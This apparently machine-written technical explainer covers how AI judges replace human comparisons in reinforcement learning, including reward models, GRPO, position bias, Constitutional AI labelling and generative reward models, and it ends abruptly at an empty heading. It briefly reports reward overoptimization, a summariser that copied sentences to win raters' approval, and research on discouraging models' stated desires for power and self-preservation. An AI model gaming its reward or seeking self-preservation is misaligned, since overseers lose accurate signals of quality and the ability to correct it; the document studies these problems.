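# Predicted preferences in place of human comparisons in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

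## What is being replaced: human comparisons in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. This works well for chess, where the rules determine who won, but nobody has written a rule for deciding which of two summaries is fairer or which of two answers is more helpful. In RLHF, people pick the better of two outputs thousands of times, and a second model learns to predict their picks. Its predictions serve as the reward. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps most of this process but has a model make the picks instead of people.

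The *policy* is the model being trained, and it can be viewed as a probability distribution over possible outputs for a given input. People compare *interactions*, which can be single replies, whole conversations, or the sequences of actions an agent took. A *judge* is any model whose predicted preference or score replaces a human's during training.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method, training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without letting them see the score. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked one, declared a tie, or marked the pair as impossible to compare. Each judgement typically took three to five seconds. For some behaviours, the researchers made the comparisons themselves. One was a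 backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify as a formula. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright with 900 choices, made in less than an hour.

The main reason to ask people for comparisons rather than scores is that people are better at comparing. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, who brought the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had the same difficulty when they asked for absolute numbers. Both groups report this more as experience from their own trials than as a measured result. Christiano and colleagues did test whether comparisons are better for the learning algorithm, by replacing the human with a program that knew the true reward. On the robotics tasks, learning from the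 program's comparisons worked much better than learning from its scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

Comparing answers is also easier than writing them. Many people who couldn't write an ideal answer can tell which of two drafts is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) makes this point about properties such as tone and safety, where no single reply is correct. Choosing between two texts remains the most common way to collect human feedback for language models, according to *DxHF* (2025).

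A choice between two responses carries little information, because it doesn't show how much better the winner was or whether both were bad. Choices are also noisy. The people who labelled the training data for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The amount of information in a comparison also depends on the length of the interaction. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the learner more information per clip but less per frame. Something similar should hold for agents. The multi-turn tool-use tasks in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) averaged around 13 turns and 30 tool calls, and a single verdict on a run that long cannot show which call was the mistake.

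### From choices to a reward

The policy first samples two or more outputs for the same input, and people then choose between them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs.

Next comes the *scalar reward model*, a judge that gives each interaction one number. Developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that produces next-word probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single score. To train it on choices they need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

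P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two interactions. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made more probable. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so training changes the scores more when the person makes the less probable choice.

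The same loss accepts a *soft label*, a preference recorded as a probability rather than a choice. On its own, a label of 0.64 for A would pull the scores towards a gap of 0.58, where the formula returns 0.64. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as 0.5 for each clip. They also assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, to allow for carelessness. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95, however far apart the scores are.

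In this model, only the differences between scores affect the predicted choices. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 predict exactly the same choices as 1.2 and 0.2, so collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish the two scales. A reward of 1.2 therefore does not by itself mean that a reply is good. Developers set the zero point by convention. In InstructGPT, replies written by the labellers score 0 on average.

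### Updating the policy

With a reward model in hand, the developers let the policy produce new outputs, score them, and raise the probability of the ones that scored well. If they did only this, the policy would drift towards outputs unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores are unreliable. Hence the *KL penalty*, a cost on how far the policy's output distribution moves from that of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise is

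E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y an output drawn from the policy π, and r the reward model's score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs. The coefficient β sets the price. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become eight times as likely as the reference model to produce a certain reply. The penalty on that reply is 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21, and a score of 1.2 counts as only 0.99.

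Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their experiments, they also asked raters to judge only the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty slows overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, but does not rule it out.

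One more piece is needed, because a raw score doesn't tell the algorithm whether an output was better or worse than expected. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. Shao and colleagues dropped that model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 of them in that work) and compares each with its siblings. The *advantage* of output i is

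A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four outputs have scores of 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.58, which gives advantages of 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. The update makes the first two outputs more likely and the last two less likely, and every token in an output gets the same advantage. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04 in DeepSeekMath.

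This suits Bradley–Terry scores, whose zero point is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every score in the group changes no advantage. But dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences. Four outputs with scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 are practically equal, yet the best gets an advantage of 1.41, slightly more than the clear winner in the first group. GRPO can therefore turn noise of a hundredth of a point in the judge's scores into a full-sized update. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias for questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. When all the scores are identical, the formula would divide by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Every advantage in such a group is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from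 it.

### The policy update already runs without people

In RLHF, a reward model trained on human choices grades most of the outputs that the policy learns from. For their text-style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues got good results with 5,000 human choices by training the policy on two million outputs scored by the reward model, or 400 for every human choice. Christiano and colleagues had people label less than 1% of their agents' interactions. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for the policy update had no human labels.

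So reinforcement learning from human feedback already uses predicted preferences in place of human ones when it updates the policy. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early demonstration of RLAIF, makes this observation and presents its method as a further step in the same direction. The difference with AI feedback is where the labels come from.

A reward model trained on human choices can be wrong because the people were careless or because the model generalised badly from their choices. AI labels add another source of error, since the labelling model may differ systematically from people, and more labels of the same kind will not reveal the difference. But AI labels are cheaper and faster to collect. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Bai and colleagues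 note that developers who change their objective need not collect new human labels.

Human comparisons are also an imperfect standard. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser on 60,000 human-labelled samples, and it mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Their raters liked the results, possibly because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

### Three ways to put a model in the rater's place

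A judge can choose between two interactions (*pairwise*) or score one alone (*pointwise*), and it can do so before or during the policy update. In practice, these options give three arrangements.

**Distilled labels.** A language model labels pairs of outputs in advance, and developers fit a scalar reward model to those labels, then train the policy as in RLHF. Bai and colleagues worked this way, with AI labels for harmlessness and human ones for helpfulness, and Lee and colleagues call it canonical RLAIF. The language model judges outputs in pairs, while the reward model scores them one at a time (pointwise) as the policy trains. Running the reward model takes little compute because it can be small. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the reward models were built on the smallest PaLM 2 model, while the largest supplied most of the labels. The reward model goes stale as training continues,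 because it learned from the initial policy's outputs and the policy's new outputs resemble those less and less. Developers can label fresh outputs and refit the reward model, but this takes time.

Live pointwise judging uses no reward model, so there is none to go stale. Lee and colleagues prompted a language model to rate each new output from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and used the rescaled result as the reward. They call this direct RLAIF. It provides the one number per output that the policy update needs. But it relies on absolute scores, which people had trouble giving consistently, and whether models have the same trouble is an empirical question.

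In live pairwise judging, the judge compares outputs of the current policy while training runs. This keeps the comparison that made human feedback workable, but GRPO needs a reward for each output, so the verdicts on pairs have to be converted. *RRC* (2026) describes comparing every sampled output with the reply the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token. The reward is the probability that the judge prefers the sampled output. Another method, which *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes as a baseline, compares all the outputs in a group with one another and rewards each by its share of wins. The number of comparisons then grows with the square of the group size, as *IRPM* (2026) points out. Eight outputs make 28 pairs, and the 64 that DeepSeekMath sampled per prompt would make 2,016.

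Online DPO (direct preference optimization on newly generated pairs of replies) avoids converting comparisons into scores. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes a version by Guo and colleagues in which the current policy produces two replies, a language model picks one, and the update raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the other.

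Developers also combine these signals with others. To train its Beam model to be helpful, accurate and safe, Reflection AI used answers checked by a program, judges applying a written rubric, and generative reward models (judges that give their verdicts as text) calibrated against human judgments. For some tasks on very long documents, where judges are less reliable, it used questions whose answers it could check with a database query.

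## Prompting a model to choose between two interactions

A developer can get predicted preferences without training a judge by showing an ordinary language model two interactions and asking which is better. Lee and colleagues call such a judge off-the-shelf, meaning its makers trained it to follow instructions in general rather than to label preferences.

### From a prompt to a probability

Lee and colleagues' prompt has up to four parts. A preamble describes the task, either with a one-line question about which response is better or with the detailed instructions that human raters usually get. One or more solved examples can follow. The prompt then gives the input text and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2. It ends with text such as "Preferred Response=", so that the obvious continuation is a 1 or a 2.

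The developer could let the model continue and record the digit it writes. But a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes one, and the probabilities of "1" and "2" also indicate how close the decision was. Lee and colleagues take the logarithms of these two probabilities and rescale them so that the results add up to 1:

P(X preferred to Y) = e^(ℓ_X) / (e^(ℓ_X) + e^(ℓ_Y))

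Here ℓ_X is the log-probability of the digit that stands for reply X, and ℓ_Y is that of the other digit. Suppose X comes first and the log-probabilities are −0.5 for "1" and −1.5 for "2". The probabilities are then 0.607 and 0.223, and the remaining 0.17 belongs to tokens that aren't answers. Dividing 0.607 by the sum of the two, 0.830, gives 0.73. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log-probabilities in place of scores, so a difference of 1 in either gives 0.73.

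Only the difference between the log-probabilities matters, so −10.5 and −11.5 would also give 0.73. But with values that low, the judge would hardly ever write either digit, which is a sign that the prompt isn't working.

The developer can keep the 0.73 as a soft label or round it to a hard label, which records only that X won. With rounding, 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same label.

### What swapping the order reveals

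The judge's preference can also depend on the order of the two responses, which is called position bias. If only the content mattered, X would get 0.73 again when the same pair is presented with Y first. If it gets 0.55 instead, X still wins, but the change in order has lowered its probability by 18 percentage points. Lee and colleagues query the judge in both orders and average the results, which here gives a soft label of 0.64.

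Log-odds can separate the judge's position bias from its preference. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 1.0 for 0.73 and 0.2 for 0.55. If first place adds a fixed amount to the log-odds and second place subtracts the same amount, the content of X contributes 0.6 (half the sum) and first place contributes 0.4 (half the difference). Given two identical replies, this judge would give the first a probability of 0.60. Content alone would give X 0.65, which is close to the simple average of 0.64.

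The bias changes only the label's confidence in this example, but in closer pairs it also changes the winner. If X's content were worth only 0.2, the judge would give X 0.65 when it came first and 0.45 when it came second, and so would pick whichever reply came first. The average, 0.55, still favours X.

Researchers usually measure position bias by counting how often a judge picks the same position after the two options are swapped. In Lee and colleagues' test on summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model did this for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In those pairs, the largest model nearly always picked the first position, while the two smaller models nearly always picked the second.

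Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping the order failed to reverse the verdict for 76% of pairs with Llama3-8B, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 25% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which ran three judges on the same set of summaries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 verdicts that depended on the order, GPT-4o-mini gave 329 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908. In 794 of those 908, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second. It is newer than GPT-4o-mini, so a developer can't assume that a more recent judge is less biased.

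The layout of the prompt also matters. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries, with 1,200 pairs per judge. One version of the prompt put the article before the two summaries, and the other put it after them. The table shows how often each judge picked the same place in both orders.

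| Judge | Article first | Article last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 32.7% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the summary listed first both times in 52% of pairs and the one listed second both times in 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%. An edit to the prompt can therefore reverse a judge's bias, so it isn't safe to measure the bias once and subtract it.

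These pairs were unusually hard to judge. Zarei and colleagues limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, and most pairs were near-paraphrases. They interpret position as a fallback the judge uses when it must choose but has little basis for choosing. The rates would probably be lower for pairs with a clear winner.

### Averaging, random order and ties

Combining the judge's results from the two orders works better when its probabilities are averaged than when its final verdicts are combined. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, reasoned in writing and then chose the first response, the second or a tie. Combining its top answers from each order gave 56.7% accuracy, with ties counted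 as half. Averaging the probabilities before choosing raised accuracy to 73.1%, because contradictory verdicts cancelled out while the probabilities behind them often still favored the better response.

Querying each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many queries as using both orders. In the worked example, the label would be 0.73 half the time and 0.55 the other half. Because the reward model's loss is linear in the label, the expected gradient is the same as with a label of 0.64, but individual gradients are noisier. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proves a similar result for a policy that learns directly from comparisons, showing that position bias adds variance but leaves the expected update unchanged. The proof assumes that the presentation order doesn't depend on what the agent did. A pipeline that always lists the newer policy's output second would break that assumption,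 and the bias would then push the policy in a consistent direction.

Zarei and colleagues found that a seemingly obvious fix, letting the judge declare a tie, often increased disagreement between the two orders when used on its own. They counted a disagreement whenever the two orders gave different results, including a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Adding the option to an ordinary prompt increased disagreement in six of eight cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement rate still rose from 53% to 70%, so the presence of the option had changed how it chose between the summaries.

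Combining the tie option with a written, criterion-by-criterion analysis of each summary reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging that had neither. But the judges declared a tie in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. This is an expensive way to collect training labels, since most of them don't show which summary is better. The study also had no human labels, so it measured only consistency and not accuracy, and a judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent.

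Evidence from fact-checking also suggests that judges underuse neutral answers. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models claims whose evidence the dataset labelled "conflicting". The prompt offered "conflicting" as a verdict, explained when to use it and gave three examples. The models still declared the claim supported or refuted in 21% to 48% of cases. When Xu asked in a fresh context whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models identified the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong. Nobody has independently checked the dataset's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

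### How Constitutional AI labelled its comparisons

Bai and colleagues used token probabilities to label harmlessness. They started with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. An assistant model wrote two replies to each prompt. Reinforcement learning started from the same assistant, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this helped because the reward model would learn from replies like those it would later score.

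A second model acted as judge. Its prompt began with several solved examples, followed in the same format by the conversation, a principle for choosing between the replies, the two replies as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The judge had been pretrained to predict text but had no further training as an assistant, so the examples helped show it what kind of answer to give.

The principles are the "constitution" of the title. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of them, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and drew one at random for each comparison. One begins with the question "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", followed by an instruction to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. Many of the 16 overlap. Drawing them at random made the reward model more robust than using a single principle, presumably because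 quirks of wording partly cancel out. The principles are also easy to change, and when some trained policies became too harsh with users, the researchers rewrote principles to discourage accusatory replies.

Each prompt produced one comparison. Bai and colleagues mixed these 182,831 AI labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on all of them. The AI labels made up 57% of the training data, and none of the human labels were for harmlessness.

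Soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an option 70%, that option was right about 70% of the time. With soft labels, the reward model can learn to score two options similarly when the judge gave them similar probabilities, instead of being trained to treat one as the clear winner.

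They then let the judge reason before it answered. They switched to a model trained to be a helpful assistant, which wrote better reasoning, and added the phrase "Let's think step-by-step". On a test of 438 comparisons, reasoning made the larger models significantly more accurate, but it also made the probabilities a poor measure of how close the two replies were. The reasoning usually stated which option was better, so by the time the model answered, one letter had a probability close to 1. That probability reflected how well the answer fit the reasoning the model had just written.

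To correct for overconfident labels, Bai and colleagues clamped them, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more. Without clamping, the trained policies gave more extreme responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.98 corresponds to a gap of 3.9 between the reward model's two scores, while a label of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of 0.4. Since almost every label was originally close to 0 or 1, the narrower range changed almost all of them to 0.4 or 0.6. Clamping therefore keeps the judge's choice and stops the reward model from learning the judge's overconfidence, but it doesn't restore the lost information about close pairs. Bai and colleagues compared the label types by the general quality of the responses and give no figures for the differences.

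Later work at Anthropic reused the prompt almost unchanged. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to discourage five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. They wrote four principles for each trait and sampled one per question. They also tried a constitution made up only of different wordings of one principle, to do what is best for humanity. The reward model trained on the resulting labels discouraged the traits almost as well as the one trained on specific principles, though specific principles gave finer control over particular harms. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a very general principle also leaves the judge to decide questions of value that a longer list would answer explicitly.

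### Wording, examples, reasoning and size

Lee and colleagues tested how the prompt affects the judge's agreement with human labels. They used 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. Agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge's more probable choice matches the human one. These are the results for the largest PaLM 2 model.

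| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, 1 example | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Base, 2 examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt for summaries beat the base prompt by only 1.9 points. With this many comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. Detailed instructions helped with summaries but made no clear difference on the other tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that judging summaries is more complex and therefore benefits more from explanation.

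Examples helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, eight examples combined with the detailed instructions cut agreement to 69.8%. The researchers tried ten different examples with the base prompt to check whether they had picked a bad one. The best only matched the 76.1% agreement that the judge reached without an example.

The size of the judge mattered far more than the wording. On summaries, the largest model agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs, the middle one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. Lee and colleagues name position bias as one possible reason, and a rough calculation suggests it could be a big one. The smallest model gave contradictory answers on 56% of pairs. If its averaged labels were no better than a coin toss on those, it must have agreed with people on about 79% of the rest to reach 62.7% overall. The same calculation gives 84% for the largest model. On that assumption,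 the smallest model's extra contradictions account for 11 to 13 points of the 15-point gap between the two models.

The judge's 78% is above the 73% to 77% rate at which human raters agreed with one another on this dataset. But the comparison favors the judge, because Lee and colleagues kept only summaries on which the human rater had been very confident.

The evidence on asking the judge to reason first is less settled. Reasoning helped on summaries in Lee and colleagues' tests. The judge wrote an explanation, and they then read a probability from a second prompt that contained the explanation and ended with "Preferred Response=". Wang and colleagues found that the effect depends on the judge. On RewardBench, GPT-4o was right 88.6% of the time with reasoning and 90.5% without, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was right 74.2% of the time with reasoning and 68.6% without. Wang and colleagues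 also measured the overconfidence that Bai and colleagues had run into. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it.

A developer who wants both reasoning and soft labels can sample several pieces of reasoning and average the verdicts. If four out of five favour X, the label is about 0.8. Bai and colleagues saw a small gain in accuracy from averaging five samples, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging consistently lowered agreement with people, so the method isn't dependable.

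Models also have some of the difficulty that humans have with absolute scores. Yu found that language-model judges were 7 to 10 points more accurate when they compared two outcomes than when they scored each alone, and the advantage was larger for the stronger judge. In Wang and colleagues' tests without reasoning, GPT-4o did better when it compared responses (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%), but Llama-3.1-8B did better when it scored them separately. A weak judge may be unable to handle two texts at once. It also has more position bias, which cannot arise when the prompt contains only one response.

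None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well agree with people more often and depend less on the order of the two interactions. But the newer judges above differ enough that a developer should run the swap test on the judge and prompt they plan to use.

### Comparing conversations and trajectories

The simplest way to compare conversations is to compare two versions of the last reply. Lambert's textbook describes this as the normal practice when people label conversations. Both versions share everything before the last reply, so a judge's prompt hardly changes. Developers can also collect a preference at every turn and continue from the chosen reply.

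Preferences between single turns can favor a response that makes the conversation worse. For example, a clarifying question may look worse than an immediate answer at the second turn but lead to a better result by the sixth. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) therefore compares two complete conversations that begin from the same context, because only the whole conversation shows whether it achieved its goal.

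Agents raise a further problem because their behaviour isn't always text. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, trained simulated robot arms to press buttons and open doors, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. They cut each trajectory into ten-step segments and wrote each segment as lists of coordinates giving the gripper's position at each step, the object's position, and the target. The prompt explained the lists and asked the judge to analyse how the two trajectories differed, then answer 1 or 2 to choose a trajectory, or 0 if it was unsure or saw no significant difference.

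Tu and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders and discarded the pair unless the judge chose the same trajectory both times. This rule removed 34% to 38% of pairs. They measured accuracy against a program that had access to each task's true reward. Across four tasks, the judge's labels were 65% to 72% accurate with the rule and 60% to 66% without it. Part of that gain is automatic, because the rule removes the pairs that are hardest for the judge.

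Tu and colleagues found that keeping the contradictory pairs and labeling them 0.5, instead of discarding them, made the reward model worse. They explain that early in training the judge could barely tell the trajectories apart and produced many unfounded labels. A label of 0.5 also pulls the two trajectories' scores together. If one trajectory was better, the label erases a true difference, and with more than a third of pairs affected, these errors add up. When a pair is discarded, other comparisons determine the gap between its scores.

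This result isn't evidence against averaging probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did. Tu and colleagues' judge returned a digit, so two contradictory verdicts could only average to exactly 0.5. Averaged probabilities usually still favor one interaction, and Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that this remaining preference is informative. Discarding contradictory verdicts makes most sense when the developer has only the text of the verdict.

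Early failures are the hardest cases to judge. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, one arm drifts upwards and the other moves left and back, and neither gets near the button. When they used GPT-4o-mini without safeguards, its labels on the button task were only 58% accurate and the policy stayed poor throughout. They mainly addressed this by having the judge write an imaginary trajectory that reached the goal, then adding it to the training data, labelled as better than a real one. Yu had the same problem in a landing task. The language-model judge was close to chance on pairs of near-equal failures, which make up most pairs early in training, and the resulting policies landed far less often than those trained on perfect comparisons.

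On the drawer-opening task, the stronger GPT-4o labelled pairs more accurately than GPT-4o-mini and called more of them equal, but it cost about 20 times as much per token.

A software agent's trajectory is closer to text, but it can be very long. *AgentLens* (2026) compares coding agents on one quality at a time, such as tool use or the quality of tests. The judge's prompt contains both trajectories and an earlier review of each for that quality. This gives the judge the same kind of evidence about both agents and reduces position bias, but a mistake in a review can carry over into the comparison. The score is relative, so two agents that fail in the same way tie.

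### What a transcript leaves out

A judge can only assess what the developer includes in the prompt. Tu and colleagues removed the rotation of objects from their robot data because their tasks didn't need it. Without it, their judge couldn't have told success from failure in a task such as pouring from a cup. They also took exact coordinates from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to estimate them from cameras. Images can leave out information too, since a single picture of an arm beside a drawer doesn't show whether the arm is approaching or moving away.

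The format of a transcript determines which mistakes a judge can see. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, offers two ways to write out an agent's run, one with only the tool calls and their results and one that adds the agent's thoughts. In KC's example, an agent looks up the weather in Paris and the tool returns 15°C. From the short version, a judge can check that the agent asked about the right city, but not that it was 15°C there. KC's test suite includes trajectories with altered tool results and calls to tools that don't exist, but the paper reports no findings for them. A judge could catch an altered result only if it contradicted something else in the transcript, and could reliably catch an invented tool only if the prompt listed the real ones. Adding the agent's thoughts shows why it acted, but KC warns that a judge may prefer the smoother-sounding run even when its tool calls are wrong.

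Some developers avoid long transcripts by showing the judge only the final state, which hides how the agent got there. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) instead has the judge assess every step taken by agents that operate a computer, sometimes over hundreds of steps. For each step, the judge has to identify which of the task's subgoals the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the step made progress towards it. This is a far larger task than choosing between two summaries, and it gives the judge many more chances to make a mistake.

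## Training a model to predict preferences

A developer who has pairs labelled by people or by another model can train a judge on them instead of relying on a prompt. The judge can be a scalar reward model or a *generative judge*, which gives its verdict as text. Developers can train a generative judge to write only the verdict or to write out its reasoning first.

### Three training objectives

A scalar reward model learns from soft labels by cross-entropy. Let p be the soft label for A and Δ the gap between the scores, r_A − r_B. The loss for the pair is

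L = −p · log sigmoid(Δ) − (1 − p) · log(1 − sigmoid(Δ))

When p is 1, the second term vanishes and this becomes the ordinary loss for a human choice. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is sigmoid(Δ) − p, so training stops moving the scores once the predicted probability equals the label. For example, if a pair has a label of 0.64 and a current gap of 1, the predicted probability is 0.73, the slope is 0.09, and the update narrows the gap slightly. With a hard label of 1, the slope would be −0.27 and the update would widen the gap. Further updates would keep widening it, however large it became, so a reward model trained on hard labels can end up far more confident than the judge that supplied them.

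A verdict-only judge reads both interactions in one prompt and writes a single token, such as A or B. Its loss is the usual next-token loss on the correct token I:

L = −log π(I | x, A, B)

Here x is the input and π is the probability the judge gives to the token. If the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36. The model needs no new output layer, so training starts from a judge that already works when prompted. The judge's preferences don't have to come from a difference between two scores.

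A reasoning judge writes some reasoning z and then the verdict. If developers have reasoning for it to imitate, the loss has two terms:

L = −log π(z | x, A, B) − log π(I | x, A, B, z)

Preference data contains verdicts but no reasoning, so the reasoning z has to come from another source. The training methods differ mainly in what that source is and in whether the judge also learns from reasoning that led to a wrong verdict.

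### Generative reward models

Both generative objectives, in the form given here, come from *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as the judge. To train it to reason, they used a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner. The judge writes reasoning and a verdict for each training pair, and the researchers discard the cases with wrong verdicts and train the judge on the rest. They then repeat this with the improved judge.

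A second version also uses reasoning that reached the wrong verdict. It matches this with reasoning that reached the right verdict on the same pair, and trains the judge with DPO to prefer the latter.

Mahan and colleagues trained one set of judges on UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs of replies to general instructions, and another on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They tested each set on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on RewardBench, which they did not use for training. Each generative judge's verdict is the majority vote of 32 samples.

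| Judge | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench, reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Scalar reward model | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Verdict only | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Reasoning, trained with DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The trained judges scored similarly on familiar data, with the reasoning judge slightly behind on UltraInteract. Their scores differed much more on unfamiliar data. The scalar model that was right about 94% of the time on UltraInteract did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions, presumably because it had learned features of the training set that don't carry over. On the same questions, the reasoning judge scored more than 10 points higher than the untrained model, but on the rest of RewardBench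 it scored slightly lower, at 75.0% compared with 78.0%.

With plain bootstrapping, the judge trained only on its own successful reasoning and scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, about the same as the untrained model. One likely reason is that a verdict has only two possible values, so a judge that guesses is right half the time, whereas bad reasoning rarely produces the right answer to a mathematics problem. If a judge properly works out 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it gets 70% right, and 43% of the reasoning kept for training comes from lucky guesses.

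It also matters where the reasoning comes from. Mahan and colleagues showed a model the correct verdict and asked it to write reasoning that led there. A judge trained on these texts matched the DPO version on familiar data but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Training entirely on GPT-4's reasoning lowered UltraFeedback accuracy to 62.6%. When GPT-4 supplied only the first round and the judge supplied the later ones, accuracy reached 71.7%. The researchers suspect that a judge can imitate reasoning from another source on familiar pairs but does something different on new ones.

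Results for a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters are weak evidence of how accurate judges are now. But later work with other models and datasets also found that judges need to learn from their own reasoning, including when it fails.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

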